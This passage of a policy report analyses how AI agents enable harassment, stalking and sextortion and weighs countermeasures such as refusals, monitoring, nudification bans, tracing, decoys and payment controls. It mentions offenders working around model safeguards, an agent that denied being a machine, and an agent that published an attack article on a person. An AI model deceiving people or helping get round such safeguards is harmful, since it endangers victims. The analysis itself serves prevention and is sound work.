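These cases all became public because they were new or because someone went to prison. The Shambaugh case drew attention as the first of its kind, and later ones like it may not make the news. Florence and Strahler received long sentences for extreme conduct, so their cases are a poor guide to more ordinary ones, such as a former partner who sends abuse for a few weeks. One reader of Shambaugh's blog commented that she had deleted a social media page after a stalker flooded it with 300 bots carrying her personal information. Nobody has verified her account, and cases like hers usually leave no record beyond a comment.

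Efforts to collect these cases have barely begun. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, has entries for both Shambaugh and Dadig, but it covers every kind of AI failure and relies mostly on published reports. On November 14, J. Nathan Matias (2026), who studies behavior on online platforms, asked on social media for examples of agents used to harass or intimidate people, and asked whether anyone was gathering them. He expects both deliberate and unintended harassment to become more common.

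Courts are also slow. Florence was sentenced about ten months after his arrest, Dadig about eleven months after the first charges and Strahler about twenty. OpenClaw appeared only in early 2026, so most people who have used such agents to harass someone would not have been sentenced yet, even if the police had caught them immediately. The lack of convictions for agent-run harassment is therefore weak evidence that it is rare.

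## Countermeasures that raise the effort and the risk

Florence harassed women for 16 years before his arrest, and Strahler continued after he was first charged. Companies and governments can act sooner by making harassment and extortion harder to carry out or more likely to expose the person responsible. Several such measures are in use, but few have been properly evaluated.

### Refusals, monitoring and account bans

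A model provider can train its model to refuse harmful requests, watch conversations for misuse, and close the accounts of people who break its rules. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how the maker of ChatGPT combines these measures. Automated systems flag some of what users write and do. Trained staff then read the flagged conversation along with the surrounding ones, and decide whether to dismiss the flag, ban the user or investigate further. A ban can cover the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. The rules prohibit threats, intimidation and harassment, although the document is mostly about violence.

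Refusals by AI models are most useful against extortion at the fourth step, the threat. Monitoring can catch some of what refusals miss, such as a user who asks for forty stern messages to a former girlfriend in a week, when each request looks harmless on its own.

A ban raises the effort only if the user can't easily come back. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a user who went on to kill eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, early in 2026. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to a Canadian minister that the company has a system for spotting banned users who return. OpenAI found the killer's second account only after the killer's name became public. A company that can miss someone it banned over violent activities will probably miss many ordinary harassers.

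Losing an account also does limited damage to an organized offender. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts used by romance scammers and by people posing as law firms and American officials. Several of them also used other tools, including social media accounts, which a ChatGPT ban does not affect.

These safeguards also burden innocent users. When a woman pastes her former partner's threats into a chatbot to ask how to respond, her message contains his words. If the system flags it, a stranger reads the conversation.

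### Whether blocked users move to open-weight models

There is a good argument that safeguards only move abuse to other models. Open-weight models trail the best commercial ones by months, which matters for difficult programming but not for sending thirty insulting messages a day. Czybik and colleagues got their 10% click rate from fairly small open-weight models. The agent that befriended Gressel's volunteers ran mainly on a commercial model from early 2025, which the best open-weight models have presumably overtaken. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Some offenders don't even need one, since several companies' chatbots have complied with requests that others refused.

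The opposing argument is that most people rely on a few convenient products and won't go to much trouble to replace them. Forum members who tried open-weight models found them slow and demanding to run. When PayPal cut off a large booter (a DDoS-for-hire service), only 11% of its PayPal customers found another way to pay. Fear may also deter requests that a company wouldn't block, because users can't tell which conversations somebody will read and may need the same account for work. A refusal also makes it clear to the user that the request is wrong, which removes an excuse.

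Grok provides the best direct evidence, since the share of its images that showed people in minimal attire fell steeply after X restricted it. Nobody tracked whether users went elsewhere, so total abuse may have fallen by less. But specialized sites had offered to undress people in photographs for years, and the flood of such images on X came only when one public reply was enough to make one. Many of those users had presumably never bothered with the specialized sites, and it seems unlikely that they all started using them in January.

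Safeguards therefore probably prevent much casual abuse and push much professional abuse elsewhere. Judging by forum posts, they also seem to slow professionals down, but that benefit will shrink as open-weight models improve. The benefit against casual offenders depends on how hard it is to set up an alternative model, and an agent may soon be able to do that in a few minutes. The agent's provider can't do much to prevent this by making the agent refuse, because installing a model is an ordinary request.

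### Bans on nudification tools

Since December 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited selling, putting into service or using an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. Providers of AI systems must build in adequate safeguards against such material before they can sell in the EU (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). National market authorities enforce the rule, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of annual turnover.

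The ban targets the pressure step, aiming to deprive extortionists of a picture to threaten with and people who want to humiliate a woman of the means to do it. Read literally, though, the wording has a gap, because many of Grok's pictures in January showed women in bikinis, and such pictures may show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity. Regulators and courts will have to decide how broadly to interpret the wording.

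The ban is only a few days old and can't have been evaluated yet, but narrower measures have had some success. In Australia, three sites that drew 100,000 visits a month from Australians withdrew after an official warning, according to Al Jazeera's *Australia clamps downs on ‘nudify’ sites used for AI-generated child abuse* (2025). A lawsuit by San Francisco's city attorney led to two settlements and the closure of 11 sites in California, according to Indicator's *San Francisco’s city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*. But the market is much larger. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 sites with more than 40 million combined monthly visitors. People in Britain could reach 163 of them in April 2026, and only two of those checked that users were adults. Ten of the leading sites had 4% more traffic in October 2025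 than six months earlier, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) is the most careful study of displacement. On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, making it almost certain to become law. Within a week, the forum Mr. Deepfakes announced that it was closing because a service provider had cut it off. The study examined three other forums that host sexual fakes, using a method called synthetic control to estimate what would have happened on each one without these events. The estimate came from a weighted mixture of the forum's other pornographic sections that had tracked its section for fakes beforehand. Posts and requests for fakes ended up above the estimate and stayed there.

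Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events moved the activity without reducing it. The finding that it didn't fall looks solid, but displacement is harder to establish, because AI tools were improving throughout 2025 and ordinary pornography is a poor guide to how fast fakes would have grown without the two events. On one forum the rise began before either event. Two of the forums also held more posts of this kind than Mr. Deepfakes ever had, so its users had obvious places to go. The researchers found no sign that any of the forums was removing material. The study therefore shows what happens when a government announces a law and one site closes, but not what steady enforcement would do.

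Cutting off the supply of newcomers to nudification sites may work better than acting against each site. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 52% of visits to the ten most popular sites came from people who went straight to the address, 25% from search engines and 2.7% from display advertisements, though an advertisement seen once may lead to many direct visits later. Meta is still struggling to keep such advertisements off its platforms. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* counted 11,336 since February 2026. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them, after they had reached millions of users. Apple and Google did better. In March 2026 researchers could easily find nudification apps in both companies' stores, but by June the same searches no longer turned them up. Cutting off newcomers in this way resembles HackForums closing its booter section, which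 had the longest-lasting effect of any action against booters.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that a fairly small number of linked operators run many of the sites and rely on the same hosting, so a host that withdrew service could disrupt many of them at once. The disruption might not last, though, since booter operators learned to return within hours.

Laws of this kind bind companies with something to lose. After Britain required age checks on pornography, Pornhub's owner complained to BBC News that traffic had grown at sites that ignored the rule. The company has a commercial reason to say so, but the complaint is plausible. A nudification ban will probably have the same unequal effect. Its main value may be to stop another large company from offering such a tool free to hundreds of millions of people, as X did. The burden on innocent users looks small because the ban allows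 images made with consent, though some photo-editing apps and the clothes-changing tools that fashion sellers use will probably refuse harmless requests.

### Identifying agents and tracing their operators

Since August 2, 2026, the EU has also required AI providers to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, and those who publish deepfakes to disclose them, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. Providers must also mark AI-made material in a way that software can detect. Jarovsky notes that systems already on sale before August 2 had until December 2 to comply.

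A label would have spoiled the deception in Gressel's experiment, where the agent denied being a machine. But an offender who builds his own agent can leave the label out, and a victim who has learned to expect labels may trust an unlabeled account too much. The mark in a picture is more useful to victims because it can help them show that the image is fake.

Shambaugh knew that an agent had attacked him but couldn't find out whose it was. Tracing an agent requires a record that connects it to a person, and either the model provider or the platform where the agent acts could keep that record. The platform is usually better placed to keep it, because an operator like MJ Rathbun's can spread the work over several model providers. A platform could require every automated account to have a verified operator and release the operator's name only to a court, an arrangement much like Call Trace.

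Evidence from telephones on whether tracing deters abuse is mixed. Caller ID apparently discouraged some callers, but verifying numbers did not reduce robocalls, partly because some calls could still get through unverified. Checking the operators of AI agents would have the same problem if some platforms didn't do it.

The records that AI companies keep also do little to deter offenders unless police request them. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 146 government requests for the content of accounts in the first half of 2026, 620 for other account data and 28 emergency requests. These cover every kind of crime, whereas the FBI alone received 21,557 complaints of harassment and stalking in 2025. AI may have played no part in most of those cases, but the figures suggest that police seldom ask AI companies for evidence.

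Sites could also require each account holder to prove that they are a person, ideally without revealing which person. If everyone could obtain only one such proof per site, an extortionist could no longer open a thousand accounts. He might rent other people's accounts, as thieves already do with bank accounts, but he would have to pay the owners, and they could become witnesses. The proof would not stop a stalker who needs only one account.

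Identity checks can hurt the people they are supposed to protect. A woman who has left a violent partner may need to ask for advice under another name, and a dissident may live under a government that can demand the record. Companies also lose data, and sextortion spammers have already used leaked passwords. Pennsylvania's regulator dealt with the same problem in 1989 by letting people at risk hide their phone numbers. Requiring names only from people who run automated accounts would preserve most of this anonymity. But an offender can pass his agent off as a person, so the platform has to be able to detect automated accounts.

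### Limits on contact

A platform can limit how many strangers an account may write to, restrict new accounts more tightly, and stop adults from messaging minors they don't know. These limits block the third step, contact. Platforms that have tried them could compare abuse before and after, but no such evaluation has been found, so the case for these limits rests mostly on arithmetic.

In the earlier example, the extortionist gained $1.50 on average from threatening someone with a 1% chance of paying. Suppose each account costs him $5 in phone numbers and setup, and the platform shuts it down after it messages three strangers. That adds $1.67 per person, so he now loses 17 cents on average. The 900 people in that group are no longer worth threatening, though the 90 with a 5% chance of paying still bring him about $7.80 each. If the account lasts for 100 strangers, the added cost is only five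 cents per person, and threatening both groups remains profitable.

Such limits would do little to stop a man with one target. After Darren Zhou's girlfriend left him in March 2026, she tried several times to block him, but he kept calling and texting from temporary numbers generated by apps, according to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese account of the case. The victim has to block each new number, and an agent could make it trivial for the offender to keep switching. She would be better off with a setting that rejects every new or unknown account for a while, though she would miss some messages she wants, perhaps from a new employer or a lawyer.

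Default limits on messages from strangers to minors seem the most promising, because the usual sextortion case begins with a fake account writing to a teenage boy. An offender who can't reach him on one app will look for him on another, so the apps would have to act together. They would also have to know who is a minor, which brings back the problem of identity checks. Similar limits for adults would burden journalists, small businesses and anyone looking for a lost relative.

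### Reporting threats to the police

OpenAI refers a user to the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Colton describes the case of Zhou, who over about two months sent ChatGPT messages that named weapons he claimed to have bought and gave details of his former girlfriend's movements. In May OpenAI made an emergency disclosure to the FBI, which passed it to the sheriff. Detectives compared the chats with anonymous messages that the former girlfriend had saved, and found details in both that pointed to Zhou. He received eight years of probation on charges of aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a communication device. He must wear a GPS ankle monitor for the first two years and may not contact her.

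The referral warned the police, and the chats helped to show who was behind the disposable numbers. Such reports are still rare, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which draws on USA Today.

OpenAI did not refer the Tumbler Ridge killer's account to police. AM 920 The Answer's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* reports that staff reviewed the account in June 2025 and saw no credible or imminent planning. The company has since loosened its referral criteria, and a user no longer has to have mentioned a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account today.

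Looser criteria will also flag more people who would never hurt anyone, which is a serious problem with so many users. If one in a million of 500 million users were planning to kill someone, a detector that found 80% of them and wrongly flagged one innocent user in 10,000 would produce 400 correct alarms and about 50,000 false ones. Human reviewers would have to separate the two using only the text. If they confirm a false alarm, police go to the home of someone who was venting or writing fiction, and if they dismiss a real threat, someone may be killed.

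AI companies can find harassers more reliably by investigating victims' complaints. A person whom a victim has named is far more likely to be a harasser than one whom software picks out from half a billion people. The company would still need to check each complaint, because a stalker can file one against his victim. A San Francisco woman has sued OpenAI, claiming that it ignored her pleas for help while ChatGPT fed her former partner's delusions and he escalated to threats, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her*. A court has yet to test her claims.

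Publicity about these cases will probably teach some offenders to keep quiet or to use a model on their own computers. Huxiu also raises the concern that people with violent thoughts may stop talking about them at all. Most harassment will never reach the threshold, since a hundred abusive messages may contain no sign of physical danger.

### Decoys

Researchers have also used language models to pose as victims. In *The Imitation Game*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) built LURE, a system that looks for offenders on the messaging app Telegram and talks to them while posing as an interested customer. They used it on sellers of illicit sexual video chats, a trade that often leads to fraud or blackmail. LURE wrote to 53 of 120 suspected sellers. Fifteen never answered, eight broke off early, and 30 conversed naturally. The median conversation lasted three rounds.

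Three rounds probably waste very little of a seller's time. The payment details are more useful. All 30 sellers disclosed at least one way to pay them, 62 in total, which could give a bank or the police something to act on. A person checked every message before LURE sent it, in case the seller turned out to be harmless, so the experiment doesn't show how the system would behave unsupervised or at scale. The experiment also targeted sellers who want strangers to write to them. An extortionist chooses his victims, so a decoy has to look like someone he would choose.

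Decoy profiles could be much more effective against an extortionist who uses cheap AI agents than against one who works by hand. If one profile in 1,000 is a decoy, an extortionist who contacts ten profiles by hand has a 1% chance of reaching a decoy. If he uses an agent to contact 1,000 profiles, the chance is 63%. Decoys could therefore make large numbers of attempts risky for the offender, even when every message is different and comes from another account. Real people would sometimes write to a decoy in good faith, which is an argument for keeping decoys few and their conversations brief.

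A stalker will never meet a decoy, since he isn't looking for anyone new.

### Ranking the measures by evidence

The order below reflects how good the evidence is that a measure reduces abuse. A measure near the bottom may still work.

| Rank | Instrumental offenders | Expressive offenders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safeguards: forum members complain about them and waste time on workarounds | Safeguards: Grok's sexualized images fell sharply after X restricted it |
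| 2 | Decoys: sellers revealed payment details, but nobody measured a fall in crime | Tracing: complaints about abusive calls fell where Caller ID was available |
| 3 | Tracing: verifying phone numbers did not bring robocalls down | Police referral: one stalker arrested, one killer missed |
| 4 | Nudification bans: some sites left a country or closed, while total traffic held up | Nudification bans: the same, and fakes kept growing on other forums |
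| 5 | Contact limits: arithmetic only | Contact limits: one victim's blocks failed |
| 6 | Police referral: no cases, and little reason for these offenders to confide | Decoys: no reason for most of these offenders to approach one |

Even the evidence in the top row is modest. Complaints from forum members don't measure crime, and X restricted Grok when public anger was at its height, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The evidence on tracing concerns telephones, and most of it is more than thirty years old.

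Contact limits rank low mainly because platforms haven't published tests of them, but they would be the easiest of these measures to test. A social network could apply a stricter limit to a random half of its new accounts for a month, then compare how many people block or report the accounts in each half. It could also count the innocent users who hit the limit.

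## Countermeasures that reduce the reward

An extortion attempt is profitable when the chance that the victim pays, multiplied by the amount paid, exceeds the cost of the attempt. Once an agent has cut that cost to a cent and a half, adding another cent or two deters few extortionists, so the main option left is to reduce the reward.

Cutting the reward won't necessarily stop the messages. In the invented population of 10,000 people, an extortionist who pays 1.5 cents per attempt and has no trouble collecting would threaten everybody and clear about $4,950. Suppose banks and payment companies then stopped 90% of the payments. Threatening even the least promising person would earn two cents on average, so he would still threaten all 10,000. But he would clear only $360, and he might decide that isn't worth the trouble of running the accounts. Victims would keep more of their money either way,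 but they would receive fewer threats only if offenders like him gave up.

### Where the money passes

In *Online sextortion*, Edwards and Hollely (2023) analysed 23,705 anonymous victim reports published since 2013 by the support forum Scam Survivors. Of the victims who named a payment method, 74% named Western Union and 12% MoneyGram, so for years two money-transfer companies could have interrupted most of these payments. In the 517 reports from 2022 to mid-2023, Western Union and PayPal each had a 26% share, and gift cards and payment apps made up much of the rest. PayPal's share over the whole decade was 3%. The change may have had nothing to do with countermeasures, since people in general moved to apps in those years, but a control at any one company now covers a smaller share of sextortion payments.

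*Understanding Scam Trends and Rail Paths from Reddit Self-Disclosure Narratives* (2026), an analysis of victims' posts, finds that extortion and job scams involve the longest chains of communication channels, platforms and payment services. A long chain gives more companies a chance to notice something wrong, though each sees only its own part.

Limits on large transfers miss most payments by young victims. *Trends in Financial Sextortion* (2024), by the American child-safety nonprofit Thorn, examined reports sent to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children between 2020 and 2023 and found a median demand of $390 and a median payment of $100. Since 2024, California has capped each customer's deposits at cryptocurrency machines at $1,000 a day. This may protect a pensioner's savings, but it won't stop a teenager from sending $100.

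Delaying payments could do more than capping them, because these offenders rely on rushing their victims. Thorn describes countdowns, and threats to release the picture if the child left the video call or answered too slowly. Since October 2024, British law has let banks hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours. Even an overnight hold would give a child time to tell somebody before the money is sent. But people like payment apps because they are instant, and holding every small payment between friends would annoy millions of customers. A narrower rule could hold only a young customer's first payment to a stranger. Nobody appears to have published figures on how much money such holds have kept from extortionists.

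Payment companies can also monitor the accounts that receive money. A single $50 payment looks ordinary, but an account that receives $50 from each of forty strangers, many of them teenagers, does not. Closing such accounts sooner could help a great deal, because money mules are scarce. The offender with three mules, each able to receive two payments, threatened 70 people to collect six times. If banks closed each account after one payment, he could collect only three times. On average, he could do that by threatening only his ten best prospects, which is no more people than he threatened by hand.

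Gift cards get around this control because the victim only has to send a code. Cryptocurrency also gets around it, but neither seems to be the main route for young victims. In Thorn's *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025), a survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, 79% of the victims who had faced a demand for money named payment apps, 23% gift cards and 20% cryptocurrency. These percentages are rough because the group had only about 60 people.

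Payment controls don't help victims whose extortionist wants something other than money. *Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents* (Wolbers, Cubitt and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,953 Australians aged 16 to 18, of whom 220 had experienced sextortion. Of these victims, 79% of the young men and 34% of the young women had received a financial demand, while 18% of the young men and 60% of the young women had received a demand for more intimate pictures. Among victims who gave in, more sent pictures (34) than anything of financial value (20), and every new picture gives the extortionist more to threaten them with.

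### Whether paying works

Estimates of how many victims pay, and what happens to them afterwards, vary a good deal.

| Source | Who it covers | Sent money or something of value | Payers who faced more demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolbers and colleagues | 220 victims found by a survey | 9% | Not asked |
| George Herald | More than 5,000 Reddit posts | 26% | 55% |
| Thorn, 2024 | Reports to NCMEC that describe effects on the victim | 38% | 27% |
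| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | More than 6,500 Reddit posts | Not given | 93% |

The second row comes from George Herald's *Sextortion scams surge worldwide as teenage boys remain primary targets* (2026), a South African newspaper's account of research on Reddit's forum for sextortion victims. The last row comes from an earlier study of the same forum, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *An Analysis of Financial Sextortion Victim Posts Published on r/Sextortion*. Thorn quotes the study's 93% figure.

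The survey is the best source on how many victims pay, because it reached people who had never reported anything. Its 9% payment rate includes victims who had received no financial demand. Of the roughly 111 who had received one, 20 (18%) paid something. If each paid the middle of the range they ticked, the average payment was about A$60, or roughly A$11 per victim who faced a financial demand. That is several hundred times the cost of having an agent write a message, though many of these offenders had first spent time obtaining a picture.

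The figures for further demands depend on what people chose to write. A brief report to NCMEC may leave out what happened later, so 27% is probably too low. People tend to post on Reddit while the threats are still arriving, so 93% is probably too high. Even by the lowest figure, more than one in four people who paid received further demands.

An extortionist who has been paid has an obvious reason to demand more, since the payment shows that the victim is frightened and has money, and he still has the compromising picture. If he works by hand, each new demand takes time he could spend on another victim. An AI agent can keep demanding money from everyone who has ever paid, so paying is likely to become less worthwhile for victims as agents spread.

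Refusing an offender's demands appears safer than his threats would lead victims to expect, at least when he is a stranger. In Thorn's 2025 survey, 17% of victims knew that the offender had carried out a threat. The share was 8% among those who knew the offender only online and 33% among those who knew him in person. In 1,837 of the older NCMEC reports, the offender had threatened to post the pictures on a particular platform, and 102 of those reports (under 6%) confirmed that he had distributed them. These are minimum figures, because victims often can't find out whether the offender has shared their pictures. Of the 127 victims described in the UK Safer Internet Centre's *Sextortion Report*, 54% were unsure whether anyone had made their pictures public.

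None of these sources compares outcomes for people who paid and people who refused. According to the newspaper's account, severely frightened victims were more likely to pay, so the two groups differed from the start. The advice to refuse, block and report therefore rests on evidence that strangers rarely carry out their threats and often demand more after being paid.

A stranger has little reason to carry out a threat. Releasing the picture uses up his leverage, earns him nothing and takes time, since he has to write to the victim's friends one by one. An agent would save him that time. Some offenders may then release pictures routinely, out of spite or to frighten victims who exchange information online, and the 8% could rise.

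Judging by the 33% figure, the danger is already greater when the offender is a partner or someone else the victim knows. *Sextortion*, a survey of 16,693 people in ten countries, found that 14.5% had received threats to distribute intimate content, most often from a current or former partner. Advice to refuse and block the offender is much less reassuring to a woman whose former husband knows where she works.

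Victims' panic also attracts others who want their money. In October 2026, a federal court temporarily halted a business that sold help to sextortion victims. According to the U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), the operator misled customers into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks.

### Taking away the audience and the picture

An extortionist who threatens exposure needs something to expose and people to show it to. Edwards and Hollely point out that a Facebook connection gives him a list of the victim's friends and relatives. They recommend better privacy controls, and helping people keep their dating identity separate from the one their family sees. In 2024 Instagram said it would hide follower lists from accounts that showed signs of scamming.

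Among the Australian teenagers, 10.4% of those who usually kept their accounts private had experienced sextortion, compared with 15.2% of those with public accounts. Teenagers who choose private accounts may also be more cautious with strangers in other ways, so the privacy setting may not explain the whole difference. An agent could rebuild much of a hidden list from tagged photographs, comments and a school's website, so hiding the list probably works best against an offender in a hurry.

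Phones and apps can also intervene when somebody is about to send a nude picture. Instagram blurs nude pictures in teenagers' private messages by default and warns teenagers before they send one. The timing is sensible, because 82% of the NCMEC reports that describe how the offender got the picture involve an exchange of pictures or a mutual video call. But 69% of all the reports don't describe this, and a warning about photographs doesn't cover a recorded video call. In Thorn's 2025 survey, 44% of victims said the offender had recorded or captured the material without their consent. A warning also can't stop an offender who fabricates a nude picture from an ordinary photograph.

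If a real picture exists, the victim can try to stop it from spreading without showing it to anyone. Two services offer this: StopNCII, which a British charity runs for adults, and NCMEC's Take It Down, for pictures taken before the age of 18. (It is separate from the American law of the same name.) They work in the same way:

1. The victim selects the picture on their own phone or computer.
2. A program on that device reduces it to a coarse pattern of light and dark and turns the pattern into a string of digits, called a hash. The picture stays on the device.
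3. The service gives the hash to the companies that take part.
4. Each company calculates hashes for the pictures its users upload and looks for close matches.

In one common method, PDQ, the hash consists of 256 ones and zeros. The hashes of two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 places on average. Resizing or compressing a picture changes only a few digits, so companies can treat two hashes that differ in about 30 places or fewer as the same picture. This catches altered copies that an exact comparison would miss.

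Hash matching works less well on generated images because they aren't copies of one another. If an offender makes ten fakes from one photograph, each with a different pose and background, their hashes will have little in common, and blocking one won't block the others. The victim also can't submit a picture she has never seen. Someone who sent a real photograph knows what the extortionist has, but a woman threatened with a fake may not see it until her colleagues do.

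Companies could search for the victim's face instead of a particular picture. That would catch new fakes, but it would require building a database of abuse victims' faces and searching everyone's uploads for them. Matching also works only at companies that take part, and a company can't compare pictures sent through an encrypted app unless the comparison runs on the user's own phone.

### The 48-hour removal duty

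Since May 19, 2026, the Take It Down Act has required American platforms to let people request the removal of intimate pictures shared without their consent. A platform must remove the picture, and any identical copies it knows of, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC (2026) announced that month that its chairman had written to 15 large companies, including Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline, and that the agency had opened a website for complaints. A platform that breaks the law may have to pay up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

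The FTC began enforcement by warning 12 companies that offer nudification tools and appeared to have no way for victims to request removal. Its letter asked them to comply immediately but made no formal finding. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained how to complain about a platform that missed the 48-hour deadline. Nobody seems to have published how many requests platforms have received or how many they met in time, so it is too early to judge compliance.

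The law deals with public posting, but extortionists often carry out their threats privately. Thorn found that offenders threatened to make pictures go viral, but many victims whose pictures did get out said the offender had sent them privately to a limited number of people. If an offender sends a picture to a boy's classmates, most will have seen it long before 48 hours have passed. The duty also doesn't extend to email.

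Removal is more useful against someone who wants to humiliate a victim publicly for a long time. Florence's fake accounts kept drawing strangers to his victims for years, and a picture that disappears after two days gives a harasser like him much less of what he wants. But the law covers only intimate pictures, so it would not have helped with a false advertisement without any, or with the article that an agent wrote about Shambaugh.

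People could also use the removal process to harass others. A request needs a signature, contact details, the location of the picture and a statement that the person depicted believes in good faith that it was published without consent. The Act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, gives the person who posted it no right to contest the removal, and sets no special penalty for false requests. Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to this before the law passed.

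Platforms have a strong incentive to remove pictures on request. If a platform thinks there is a 1% chance that ignoring a doubtful request will lead to the full penalty, ignoring it costs about $530 on average, far more than most platforms earn from any one picture. So a man who resents a former girlfriend, a swimwear model, could have an agent file a request against every photograph on her professional page, and repeat it whenever she puts them back. No documented case of this has come to light under the new law. Platforms could guard against it by restoring pictures quickly on appeal and ignoring people who repeatedly file false requests, but they would have to avoid shutting out a real victim who files often because her abuser posts often.

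### Whether fakes make blackmail less believable

Fabricated pictures might eventually weaken the threat of exposure. If everyone knows that software can put any face on any body, a victim can say that a picture is fake, and friends may believe the victim even if the picture is real. People whose real pictures have leaked would benefit most.

So far, young people's experience gives little support to this. Extortionists used crude fakes before they had good ones. Of the NCMEC reports that explained where the picture came from, 11% involved a fake or someone else's picture. In most of these, the offender had placed an ordinary photograph of the child's face beside a faceless nude of another person. The child knew the picture was false, but the threat could still work because it depended on whether classmates would believe the picture.

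In the Australian survey, two in five victims said that the offender had digitally manipulated the material. This was more common when the offender was a stranger from the internet (47%) than when the victim had met him (32%), but victims complied at almost the same rate in both groups (19.7% and 20.0%). Wolbers and colleagues don't compare compliance between real and manipulated material, so this shows only that the group with more fakes didn't have a visibly lower compliance rate.

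Denial has other weaknesses. The victim has to reach each person who received the picture, and usually doesn't know who they are. A sexual image can also humiliate someone even when nobody believes it is real. The family of the woman whom Strahler depicted with male relatives presumably did not believe the pictures, but she was still a victim. The marks that AI companies must put on generated images may also make a real picture harder to deny, because it has no such mark.

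Even if attitudes changed, attempts would fall less than one might expect. If doubt cut the chance of payment from 1% to 0.25%, a $200 demand would still be worth 50 cents on average, more than thirty times what the message costs. Someone with savings and a settled reputation might learn to dismiss such messages, but a 15-year-old who gets one at midnight is less likely to.

### When the reward is the victim's distress

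The payment controls do not affect offenders who want to frighten or control someone. Such offenders are common even in sextortion. Among the victims in Thorn's 2025 survey, 25% had faced a demand to stay in or return to a relationship, and 9% a demand to hurt themselves. Offenders whom the victim knew in person were also more likely to threaten physical harm. The reward for these offenders is the victim's fear or obedience, so reducing it means helping the victim to be less afraid and less alone.

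Support reduces the reward partly by removing the secret. If a woman has already told her sister and her manager that her former partner may send them pictures, he gains less by doing so. In Thorn's survey, though, only 23% of victims had told their parents, and one in seven had told nobody. Fifteen percent had harmed themselves, so support is worth offering even if it doesn't discourage the offender. Some help now comes from other victims. *Understanding Scam Trends* finds that Reddit communities have moved from general warnings to specific advice on how to check a suspicious claim. When the victim is a child, the IWF supports the removal of extortion pictures, according to its page *Sexually Coerced Extortion*.

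Protective orders mainly raise the risk to the offender. They help against a persistent harasser because police can arrest him for making contact without having to show that any one message was a threat, though they did not stop Dadig. An order could state that contact through software counts as contact by the person who runs it, making it harder for him to claim that his agent acted alone.

Filtering is meant to keep abuse from reaching the victim. A language model could read incoming messages, set aside the abusive ones, and keep them as evidence. Because it would judge messages by their content, it would work even against an offender who changes accounts every hour, unlike a block on one number. It would also deprive the offender of the replies that some harassers want.

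A filter that hides a harasser's messages must still let through warnings of real danger. If he writes that he is outside a woman's house, she needs to know. Somebody therefore has to see the messages, perhaps a friend or a victims' advocate, and the software has to pass on anything urgent, which it will sometimes fail to do. Getting no reply may also provoke him to write to her mother or employer, or to turn up in person.

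If a harasser has an AI agent write his messages, the victim may have to keep filtering them for months after he has stopped checking for an answer. Victims have long been told that a harasser who gets no reaction will grow bored and stop, but that advice assumes he has to write each message himself.
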